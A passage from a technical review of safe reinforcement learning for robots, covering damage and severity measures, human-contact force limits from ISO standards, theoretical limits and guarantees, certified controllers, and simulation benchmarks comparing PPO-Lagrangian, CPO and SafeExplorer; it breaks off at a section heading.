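For mechanical damage, the add-on splits the contact forces on a part into two components. One, $F_{\parallel}$, lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating, as in a blow or a drop. The other, $F_{\perp}$, lies across it, as when something squeezes or presses on the part. The damage in one step is

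$$d = k\,\max\big(a F_{\parallel} + b F_{\perp} - E,\ 0\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can take unharmed, and $k$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that. A plate has $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $E = 50$ and $k = 10$. A blow of 55 units therefore costs it 50 points of health, and a second one destroys it. A thousand blows of 49 units do nothing. Heat and liquid work in a similar way, with a safe range for each object and damage that grows outside it.

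Whoever sets these parameters decides what counts as severe. For the robot itself, Balaji and colleagues use $a = 0.01$, $b = 1$, $E = 70$ and $k = 0.2$. With these values, a blow of 1,000 units causes no damage, while a steady squeeze of 100 units destroys the robot in 17 steps. That may suit an arm that wipes counters, but it would hide the worst failures of a drone or a walking robot, whose main danger is a hard landing.

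The team used this measure in training by subtracting a multiple of the damage from the reward. They then tested how often the trained robot finished its task safely, meaning with every object's health above 95.

| Task | Kind of training | Safe completion without penalty | Safe completion with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put down a plate | From scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
| Move a cup of water | Fine-tuning | 20% | 100% |
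| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Steering a fixed policy | 13% | 33% |

The plate task gives the cleanest comparison, because both versions learned from scratch and differed only in the penalty. Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to move it closer to the target. The 20% for the cup comes from a policy trained to copy human demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning, and the 13% for the shelf seems to come from a similar policy. Some of the gain on those two tasks could therefore come from the extra training rather than the penalty.

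These figures describe robots that have finished learning. Balaji and colleagues also plot the damage per episode during training, which falls over time with the penalty. Damage to the plate stays substantially higher when there is no penalty. They do not give the total, so the number of plates a robot broke before it learned to be gentle is unknown. The penalty cannot prevent the first breakages because it applies only after damage has happened.

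Health is also hard to measure outside a simulator. When the team moved policies trained on demonstrations to a real arm, they had no health reading, so they judged by eye whether the robot had broken or spilled anything. They acknowledge that their formulas only approximate real fracture, burning and spills.

### The worst episodes

Whatever the unit of severity, an average can hide a rare disaster. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

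$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the cost of an episode, and $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)$, the *value at risk*, is the cost that only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach or exceed.

Suppose two runs of a hundred episodes both average five unsafe steps per episode, but the first has five in every episode and the second has all 500 in a single episode. With $\alpha$ at 10%, CVaR is the average of the ten worst episodes, which is 5 for the first run and 500 / 10 = 50 for the second. (When many episodes tie, as the clean ones do here, one averages the worst ten directly instead of using the formula.) With $\alpha$ at 1%, only the worst episode counts, so the figures are 5 and 500.

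Eckel and colleagues found such a difference when they tested trained policies on a task where a simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards. CPO's policies had a lower average cost than SAC-Lag's (42.6 against 57.1) but a slightly higher average over the worst half of episodes (85.2 against 83.0). CPO's average for the worst half is exactly twice its overall average, so the other half of its episodes had zero cost. With only ten test episodes for each of three runs, the gap in the worst-half averages is too small to matter, but the overall averages alone would have made CPO look clearly safer.

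An algorithm can also learn to limit CVaR instead of the average, but this does not reliably make the training itself safer. WCSAC limits CVaR and is otherwise similar to SAC-Lag. On the three established benchmark tasks that Eckel and colleagues used, its cost rate during training was lower than SAC-Lag's on two (0.18 against 0.33, and 0.19 against 0.72) and higher on the third (0.16 against 0.06).

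Estimating CVaR takes a lot of data because only the worst outcomes count toward it. If a robot trains for 20 episodes on hardware, the worst 5% is a single episode, and the estimate doesn't include disasters that haven't happened yet.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures severity only if the underlying cost reflects harm, for instance as squared speed or lost health. Suppose instead that each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and a crash ends the episode. A fatal crash then has a total cost of 1, while a harmless scrape lasting 200 steps has a total cost of 200, so CVaR ranks the scrape as more severe.

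### Contact with people

For injuries, robot safety standards set limits based on measurements of people. The current standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, allows a robot to touch a person at work as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that these limits come unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the standard requires force to be limited, but the table of values is in an annex that serves as guidance. Since September 2026, European manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the safety requirements it covers in the EU's Machinery Directive, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards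 for industrial robots*.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, prints the values. Some of them are:

| Body region | Force when trapped (N) | Force in a brief impact (N) | Pressure when trapped (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | No higher limit | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
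| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kg. The pressure limit matters most for sharp edges, and the force limit for broad or padded surfaces. The limits allow a brief impact to be up to twice as hard as a lasting squeeze, except on the skull and face.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the limits are meant to keep contact at or below the onset of pain. The pressure values come from a study of 100 people, and each is the third quartile of the pressures at which they first felt pain, so about three quarters of them felt pain at or below the limit. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that pain in 40 young men began below the limits and became unbearable only above them. The limits are thus a reasonable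 boundary for minor harm, but contact within them can still hurt.

To use a force limit for a moving robot, an engineer has to turn it into a speed. Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them for the soft tissue. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By then, it has absorbed all the kinetic energy that the pair has lost, so

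$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_{\max} = F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{m_R + m_H}{k\,m_R m_H}}$$

Suppose a robot hits someone's chest, and the chest moves like a mass of 40 kg. DGUV's test equipment represents the chest with a spring of 25 N/mm. With the brief-impact limit of 280 N, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg could move at up to 1.06 m/s, while one with an effective mass of 30 kg could move at up to 0.43 m/s. Squared speed leaves out this effect of mass, so by that measure the two robots are equally dangerous at the same speed.

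The result depends heavily on the effective mass, which is hard to know. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simple method from the final draft of the ISO standard, which estimates the effective mass as half the robot's total mass. According to the paper, forces can exceed the limits when this method is used for a heavy robot.

No learning study appears to have used these limits to grade failures during training. The closest work, including that framework, uses them to decide how fast a robot may move near people. One practical reason is that checking a contact properly takes a force gauge on a fixed stand, with the right spring and padding for the body part, and this setup cannot measure a robot stumbling into someone during training. Another is that the standard covers industrial settings and, according to ISO (2025), excludes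 places open to the public.

The limits also sort impacts only into pass and fail, and blows to the chest of 300 N and 3,000 N both fail. A study could distinguish them by reporting the peak force as a multiple of the limit, but the multiple would not show what injury to expect. The limits do not cover a person who trips over a fallen robot or gets a finger caught in a spinning propeller.

### Repair cost and lost time

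A laboratory that trains on hardware also wants to know how much a failure costs to repair, which speed, duration and simulated health do not measure. In OOPSIEVERSE, a smashed plate and a ruined laptop each lose 100 points, although the laptop costs far more to replace. Repair costs can differ just as much between two crashes at the same speed and with the same force, if one breaks a printed plastic leg and the other breaks a gearbox with no spare in stock.

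Manual resets also take time. Someone put Kahn and colleagues' car back at a starting position after every attempt, about 200 times per run. If each reset took 15 seconds, the resets took 50 minutes per run, compared with about 15 minutes of driving.

Multiplying the failure rate by the average repair time gives the time lost per hour of training, which can rank robots differently than a failure count does. A robot that falls six times an hour and takes a minute to set upright loses six minutes per hour of training. A robot that breaks once in 50 hours but then waits two weeks for a part loses almost seven hours per hour of training, even though it fails 1/300 as often.

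A laboratory could easily record the parts replaced and the hours lost after each failure, and use them to compare the cost of a broken plate with that of a broken gearbox. Injuries are better recorded separately, because if they were given a price, avoiding enough broken gearboxes could offset a broken hand in the total.

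## What theory says about avoiding every failure

A team training an expensive drone, or a robot that works next to people, would prefer to avoid every failure. Whether that is possible depends mostly on what the team knows before training starts.

### Learning with no prior knowledge

Suppose a robot can take $k$ actions. One destroys it, one completes its task, and the rest do nothing. The robot does not know which is which, so it tries them in random order until it either completes the task or destroys itself. The harmless actions only delay the outcome, and the destructive action is equally likely to come before or after the one that completes the task. The robot therefore destroys itself with probability 1/2 for any $k \ge 2$.

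A better algorithm doesn't help, because a harmless result rules out one action and gives no information about which of the others is fatal. Giving up early lowers the risk, but it lowers the chance of success by just as much. With ten actions and a limit of three tries, the robot destroys itself about 27% of the time and completes the task about 27% of the time. Without that limit, a robot facing three fatal actions destroys itself three times out of four. If it has to make ten such choices in a row, each with one fatal action, it survives them all about once in a thousand attempts.

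Real robots usually get some warning of failure, since a robot tilts before it falls and a motor heats up before it burns out. But a learner without such warning is in much the same position as the robot in the example. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude that a robot that is told only whether it has failed has to fail a few times during training.

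### Four kinds of prior knowledge

The odds improve if similar situations have similar results, because a safe trial then gives information about similar situations. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that expands outward from states known to be safe. Suppose a rover has to avoid slopes above 20 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures 10 degrees where it stands, everything within two metres is safe. It can drive there and measure again to extend the safe region. Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm explores everything that the robot can reach safely, but it never crosses a dangerous strip to reach safe ground on the other side. The weak point on a real machine is the assumption that conditions change gradually, which fails at a kerb or when a foot suddenly loses its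 grip.

Another option is to use a model with bounded error. If a model predicts that a car will stop 50 cm from a wall, and its predictions are never off by more than 20 cm, the car can safely try the manoeuvre. Checking every model within the error bound is usually impossible, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a finite number of plausible models and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. A small sample can miss the models in which the robot crashes. If these make up 10% of the plausible models, five independent draws have a 59% chance of including none of them, and it takes 29 draws to bring that chance below 5%. The real robot's behaviour may also fall outside the error bound, for instance because its gears have worn since the team measured the error.

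With a working recovery controller, the robot can try an action of unknown risk as long as the controller can still rescue it afterwards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious fallback policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the action and then hands over to the fallback. For example, if the limit on total cost is 5 and the robot has already used 2, it may go ahead when the estimate is 2.5, but the fallback acts instead when the estimate is 3.5.

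Their safety proof assumes that the fallback stays within the limit, that the team knows how abruptly the robot's motion and costs can change, and that the robot's true behavior falls within the model's uncertainty range. Each assumption can be false on hardware, and a recovery controller can fail even in simulation, as Ant's sometimes did. Some earlier methods with proofs had stricter requirements. According to Wendl and colleagues, one relied on manual resets at every time step, and another on an emergency stop that works in any state, which a drone in flight does not have.

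Earlier data can also show which actions are fatal, if a machine has already taken them. In the example with $k$ actions, if one robot destroys itself, an identical second robot can avoid the fatal action. A team that trains many such robots and shares the data loses half a robot on average and never more than one. But the data has to come from a machine that behaves the same way, and it can't show failures that haven't happened yet, so records of falls on a dry floor are little help in predicting falls on ice.

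### Three kinds of safety promise

Proofs of safety differ in what they promise:

- *A limit on expected cost*, as in a constrained Markov decision process: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big] \le d$.
- *A limit on the probability of failure* in an episode: $\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) \le p$.
- *Safety at every step*: $c_t = 0$ for all $t$.

A limit on expected cost can permit many failures. If each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 per episode, 100 falls are permitted in expectation over 2,000 episodes.

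If a fall ends the episode, a 5% limit on the probability of failure permits the same 100 falls. The two limits differ when the robot can get up and carry on. It could then fall ten times in each episode that includes a fall, for 1,000 expected falls, and still meet the 5% limit. A robot that meets the limit on expected falls always meets the limit on probability too, because the probability of at least one fall is never higher than the expected number of falls. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general point that a suitable cost limit implies a limit on the probability of failure, but the two are not equivalent.

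To have a 95% chance of completing a 2,000-episode training run without a fall, a robot needs a failure probability of about 1 in 40,000 per episode. By the rule of three, showing that a fixed policy is this safe would take about 120,000 episodes without a fall.

Only a guarantee of safety at every step rules out failures, and it needs the strongest assumptions. Wendl and colleagues assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, which puts no limit on their size. Under that assumption, there is always a tiny chance of a gust or slip that no controller can handle, so no controller can guarantee safety at every step.

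"Safety throughout learning" can therefore still allow failures. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the *expected* cost stays within the limit in every episode. With a limit of 0.05, 100 falls in 2,000 episodes would be consistent with this guarantee. They also discount costs, so later steps count for less. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, a fall at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a fall at the start.

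### A bound on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to limit the probability of failure for every policy the robot uses during training. They train a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and deliberately make it overestimate. Before each step, the robot draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot draws another.

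They also limit how much the policy can change in one update. With probability at least $1-\omega$, the failure probability of the new policy then satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta + U - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad U = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

where

- $\chi$ is the failure probability per episode that the designers allow.
- $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate on limited data. It shrinks as the robot collects more.
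- $U$ is the extra risk that one update could add by changing the policy.
- $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate.
- $\delta$ is the limit on how far one update can move the policy.
- $\epsilon_C$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action can change the expected risk in any state.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count.

The failure probability is guaranteed to stay below $\chi$ only if the critic overestimates by enough to offset $\zeta$ and $U$ together. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01, which makes $U$ equal to $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.01, $U$ is 14, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate by 0.14 on average. In the worst case, $\epsilon_C = 2$, it would have to overestimate by 28, but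 Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap its estimates at 1. The formula shows what makes an update safer, such as a smaller step or a more pessimistic critic, but it does not establish that the robots in these experiments stayed below the 3% failure probability that the team chose.

A very pessimistic critic would also reject every action, and the robot would never move. The threshold for an action is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between $\chi$ and the recent failure rate. With $\chi$ at 3% and no recent failures, the robot may take an action only if the critic's estimate of its risk is at most 0.0003. To keep the robot moving, Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop after 100 draws and let it take the action with the lowest estimate, even if that is above the threshold. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, which is also when a guarantee would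 be most useful.

The method still helped in simulation. The team tested it on five tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps, an arm pushed a block in two of the tasks, and a four-legged robot learned to walk. The method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the robots learned their tasks about as well or better. The walking robot began with a policy that could already stand. When the team set $\chi$ to zero, the robots still failed quite a few times, which the team attributes mainly to the critic's early errors. Failure rates dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes.

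They also prove that, if $\chi$ shrinks on a suitable schedule, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training doubles the upper limit. But the limit also grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot whose joints move continuously.

Mestres and colleagues prove a similar result for a different algorithm. If the first policy is safe, every later one stays close to the limit with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, the amount by which it exceeds the limit shrinks with each update, so the robot can still fail many times during training. Their formula requires about 200,000 episodes before each update for 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, with a 5% limit on the probability of failure and a sampling error of one percentage point. A second condition requires more episodes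 as the neural network gets larger.

That is feasible only in simulation, if at all. Mestres and colleagues trained their policies in a simulator and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They state that their practical version does not meet all the proof's assumptions.

### Actions that the robot can undo

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to get back. They compare it to how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter, at first staying so low that switching off the motor would still end in a safe landing.

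In their definition, someone recalls the robot at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $q$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{robot gets home from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big] \ge q$$

where $S_T$ is the robot's state at the recall. The average covers the recall time, the robot's luck and its uncertainty about the world. At $q = 0.98$, the robot has to be able to get home in 98% of cases.

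The same return policy has to work in every world the robot considers possible, except the few that the safety level allows it to ignore. Suppose a robot knows that one of two corridors leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. A way home exists, but the robot isn't safe because it might choose the wrong corridor.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It never accepts an unsafe policy, but it rejects some safe ones. In one of their examples, it doubled the estimated probability of failure. Planning was also slow, taking about 5 to 11 seconds per step on a map of 5,000 squares, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

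They tested the idea on a simulated rover, using a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
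| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, a stricter requirement meant less exploration, and at 100% the rover could not explore safely at all. These results come from a single map, but any robot that gets stuck early stops collecting data.

Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety. Drawing on Pecka and Svoboda's *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (2014), they object that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A robot whose job is to cut sheet metal or glue parts together has to do things it cannot undo. The criterion also permits some harmful actions. A robot that knocks someone over and then drives home satisfies it, unless the designers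 count the injury as part of the state the robot must restore. Reversibility seems most useful when the main danger is losing the robot, as it is on Mars.

### Choosing among certified controllers

Designers can also remove dangerous actions before learning starts. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Instead of commanding the motors directly, the learner picks from a list of controllers that engineers have designed and checked in advance. The controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors in position, speed and so on. None of the 40 simulated flights per policy ended unsafely, even when the drone picked controllers at random. By the rule of three, 40 flights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so most of the evidence for safety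 has to come from the paper's safety proof.

The proof relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a single number that measures how far the drone is from where it should be:

$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z$$

Here $z$ is a vector of 14 errors and $P$ is a fixed matrix that weights them. The states with $V(z) \le \rho$ form a region around zero error. If a controller never lets $V$ increase at the edge of this region, a drone that starts inside stays inside.

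In the first paper, each controller had its own $P$ and therefore its own region, so the drone could be inside one controller's region and outside another's. A series of badly timed switches could then carry it out of both, although each controller is safe when used alone. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a single $P$ that works for all 81 of its controllers. The learner can then switch in any order and at any rate, including at random during exploration, and the drone stays in the region as long as the model is exact.

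The restriction excludes most of what reinforcement learning might discover. The drone cannot learn a manoeuvre that none of the 81 controllers would produce, and the shared $P$ rules out combinations of controllers that might have been safe. The learner can only fine-tune. The average hovering error was 10.9 mm with learning, compared with 13.3 mm for a fixed controller from the middle of the list. Engineers also need a good model of the drone to build the list, so the method suits a machine that they already know how to fly.

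The certificate covers only the 14 errors, so it does not stop the drone from hitting an obstacle on its planned path. It also assumes that the motors never reach their limits and that sensor readings arrive without delay. When Tsai and colleagues delayed the readings by 60 ms, the drone stayed safe in every flight with the certified list, but in only 2% of flights with a second list that had no shared certificate. The second list also covered a wider range of controller settings, which may explain part of the difference. At 100 ms, no policy stayed safe.

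## What training in simulation shows

Most counts of training failures come from simulators, where a failure does no damage. When Daneshmand and colleagues trained a simulated Go1 with a standard algorithm, it fell an average of 17,458 times per run, and the simulator stood it up instantly each time. On a real Go1, with one minute for each manual reset, the resets in a single run would take 291 hours, on top of 44 hours of walking. The team did ten simulated runs for each of six methods, because fall counts vary so much between runs that they could have learned little from one or two.

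### Safety Gym

Before 2019, researchers tested safe learning on different tasks and counted violations in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to fix this. Its three simulated robots are Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each of these nine combinations of robot and task has a sparse and a cluttered version, which makes 18 environments.

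The clutter includes vases, moving objects called gremlins, dangerous areas on the floor, fixed pillars, and buttons that the robot should not press. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

Safety Gym counts constraint violations, most of which would not be physical failures during training. A dangerous area is a circle on the floor, and a robot that drives through it adds 1 to the count at each step but continues undamaged. Ray and colleagues designed the Doggo robot so that random movements should not knock it over, which makes Safety Gym a poor source of evidence about falls.

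### PPO-Lagrangian and CPO

The baseline in these experiments is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which ignores the cost. PPO collects a batch of experience and makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how far a single update can change the policy.

PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for unsafe steps and adjusts the size of the penalty, $\lambda$, during training. It solves

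$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big[J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the policy's neural network, $J_r$ is the average reward per episode, $J_c$ is the average cost per episode, and $d$ is the cost limit. In its simplest form, the update of the penalty after each batch is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

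with a small step size $\eta$. Suppose the limit is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the robot averages 75 unsafe steps per episode. The penalty then rises by 0.5 per unsafe step. If the average later drops to 15, the penalty falls by 0.1. Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, but it rises only after the robot has already exceeded the limit.

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It predicts how small changes to the policy would affect both reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to satisfy the limit. The predictions are approximate, so the new policy can still break the limit.

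Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode and three runs per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1 in every column. The cost rate covers all of training, and the other two columns describe the final policy. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate |
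|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian cut both the cost rate and the return to about a quarter of PPO's. A robot that used PPO in one episode out of four and stood still in the other three would score roughly the same on both measures. CPO reduced the return much less, but its final policies still exceeded the limit by 59% of the amount that PPO's did.

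Ray and colleagues rank any method that breaks the limit below every method that satisfies it, which puts CPO behind both Lagrangian methods. That ranking makes sense if harm begins only when the limit is exceeded. CPO looks better if every unsafe step does a little harm, because its cost rate relative to its return was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's and about the same as TRPO-Lagrangian's.

The averages don't show that Doggo, the four-legged robot, failed completely with PPO-Lagrangian. It had learned to walk and do its tasks when there was no limit. With PPO-Lagrangian, its cost rate was low (0.218), but its average return was 0.0. With CPO, it kept 55% of the return but exceeded the limit by slightly more than it did with PPO.

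CPO's poor results surprised the team, because the paper that introduced it had reported the opposite. They attribute the results to errors in CPO's predictions on tasks harder than those in the earlier tests. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the original experiments used, and they warn that their settings may not be the best for any of the algorithms.

All of these algorithms discard their data after each update, so they must keep collecting unsafe experiences to learn from them. Ray and colleagues consider this a basic limit on how safe such training can be. Newer algorithms still have this problem. In experiments by Tomilin and colleagues, a PPO variant called P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks but had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight.

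Later simulation studies are not always comparable with these results. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A violation there can mean touching a hazard, moving it, leaving a safe area or going too fast, and how much it counts depends on the task. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than competing methods on several simulated robots, but it counts violations in ten test episodes after each update, not during training.

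### SafeExplorer

Daneshmand and colleagues count falls, which are closer to what a hardware team worries about. Their method, SafeExplorer, lets the policy act freely inside a safe region and hands control to a recovery controller outside it. For Go1, the distance from a normal standing pose is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(z - 0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2}$$

where $z$ is the height of the body in metres and the angles are in radians. The robot is inside the safe region as long as $D(s) \le d$. The radius $d$ grows steadily from 0.05 to 0.20 over training. At normal height, the robot may therefore tilt by about 3 degrees at first and 11 degrees at the end, long before the 60 degrees that count as a fall.

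The recovery controller gives much less protection against a drop in height. Go1 also counts as having fallen if its body drops below 22 cm, which is only 0.08 m below its normal height of 30 cm. Once the radius passes 0.08, a fifth of the way through training, a robot that sinks straight down without tilting can fall without triggering the recovery controller.

The recovery controller is a second policy, which the team trained beforehand to make the robot stand and keep its balance. Its training episodes began in random poses, many of them close to a fall. The team then froze the policy, so it always responds to the same state with the same action.

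PPO assumes that the policy chose every action in its data, which is false when a recovery controller takes over. Suppose Go1 is tipping over and its policy proposes a long stride, but the controller makes it crouch instead and the robot stays up. If the stride is recorded as the action, training will make the policy more likely to take long strides when the robot is tipping over. The usual correction is to weight each step by the policy's probability density for the controller's action, divided by the controller's own density for that action. But a controller that always picks the same action in a given state has no probability density, so the weight is undefined.

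SafeExplorer avoids the division. The probability of a whole episode is a product of three things: the policy's choices inside the safe region, the controller's choices outside it, and the physics. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other factors disappear when one differentiates the logarithm of the product. What remains is

$$\nabla_{\theta} J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \text{safe region}} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

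Here $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the average return when the policy and the controller share control, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $a_t$, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole episode. The learner adjusts the policy only for actions that the policy chose, but it still uses what happened after a takeover to evaluate the actions that led to the takeover.

This means the policy doesn't learn what to do outside the safe region, so Daneshmand and colleagues use the actual outcome of each takeover, rather than the value function's estimate, to calculate the value of the state that triggered it. They also train the policy to imitate the controller, but only on takeovers that succeeded.

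The imitation was essential on Ant, whose recovery controller often fails. Ant fell 50,011 times per run with the corrected gradient alone, compared with 4,505 times with the biased update. Adding the calculated values reduced the falls to 35,481, while the full method had 866. On Go1, the corrected gradient alone cut falls from 2,844 to 972, although the biased update earned more reward than any other version. The mathematical correction is therefore only part of why SafeExplorer works.

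### Falls and reward on three robots

The table shows the average number of falls in a full training run and the final reward on Ant. Recovery RL and Safe Legged are earlier methods that also use a recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted both to use SafeExplorer's controllers and takeover rule.

| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
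| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer's clearest success was on Go1, where it had the fewest falls and the highest reward of the six methods, at 5,509. Go1 fell more than twice as often with CPO as with PPO, and CPO earned about a tenth of PPO's reward. Ant fell about equally often with CPO and SafeExplorer, but SafeExplorer earned more than twice the reward.

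HalfCheetah makes a weaker case for a recovery controller. SafeExplorer earned a reward of 3,855, well above the roughly 2,750 of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but falls were rare with all three. At the lowest reward threshold the team used for falls-to-success, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine after about eight falls.

When a separate set of SafeExplorer policies ran with the recovery controller switched off, HalfCheetah did not fall, Ant fell in about one of every eight episodes, and Go1 fell in about two of every five. Go1's reward also dropped by 11%, so its policy still depended on the controller after 16 million steps.

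### The cost of training a recovery controller

SafeExplorer reduced falls 255-fold on HalfCheetah, 43-fold on Ant and 21-fold on Go1 compared with PPO. The reductions are much smaller on all three robots if the falls from training the recovery controller are all counted against a single training run.

| Robot | Falls while training the controller | Reduction without them | Reduction with them |
|---|---|---|---|
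| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255× | 21× |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21× | 2.8× |

The HalfCheetah figure is rough because the 168 falls come from an older version of the software and the team no longer has the rule that ended those episodes.

Counting every failure also changes which method looks safest. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian need no recovery controller, so their counts stay the same. On Ant, SafeExplorer's total rises to 18,589 falls, 22 times as many as CPO's. On HalfCheetah, it rises to about 183, compared with 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. SafeExplorer still has the lowest count only on Go1. Using the same controller for many runs would narrow these gaps.

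A poor controller can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues showed this on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly. They collected 200 states from which the unassisted robot was almost certain to fall, and measured how often each controller could save it. They then used each controller in training:

| Share of falls the controller prevented in the test | Falls during training |
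|---|---|
| No controller | 37,954 |
| 97% | 9,634 |
| 72% | 120,080 |
| 58% | 115,608 |

With the 72% controller, the robot fell about once every 67 steps and hardly learned anything. The controller took over whenever the robot left a small safe region, including in many situations where the policy might have recovered by itself. The test takes little effort and seems worth doing before any training on hardware.

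Even the 97% controller helped little until the team changed the definition of the safe region. With the original definition, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the controller never took over. Walker2D often fell by losing height, and the distance formula gave height too little weight, as it appears to on Go1.

### Limits that the algorithms did not keep
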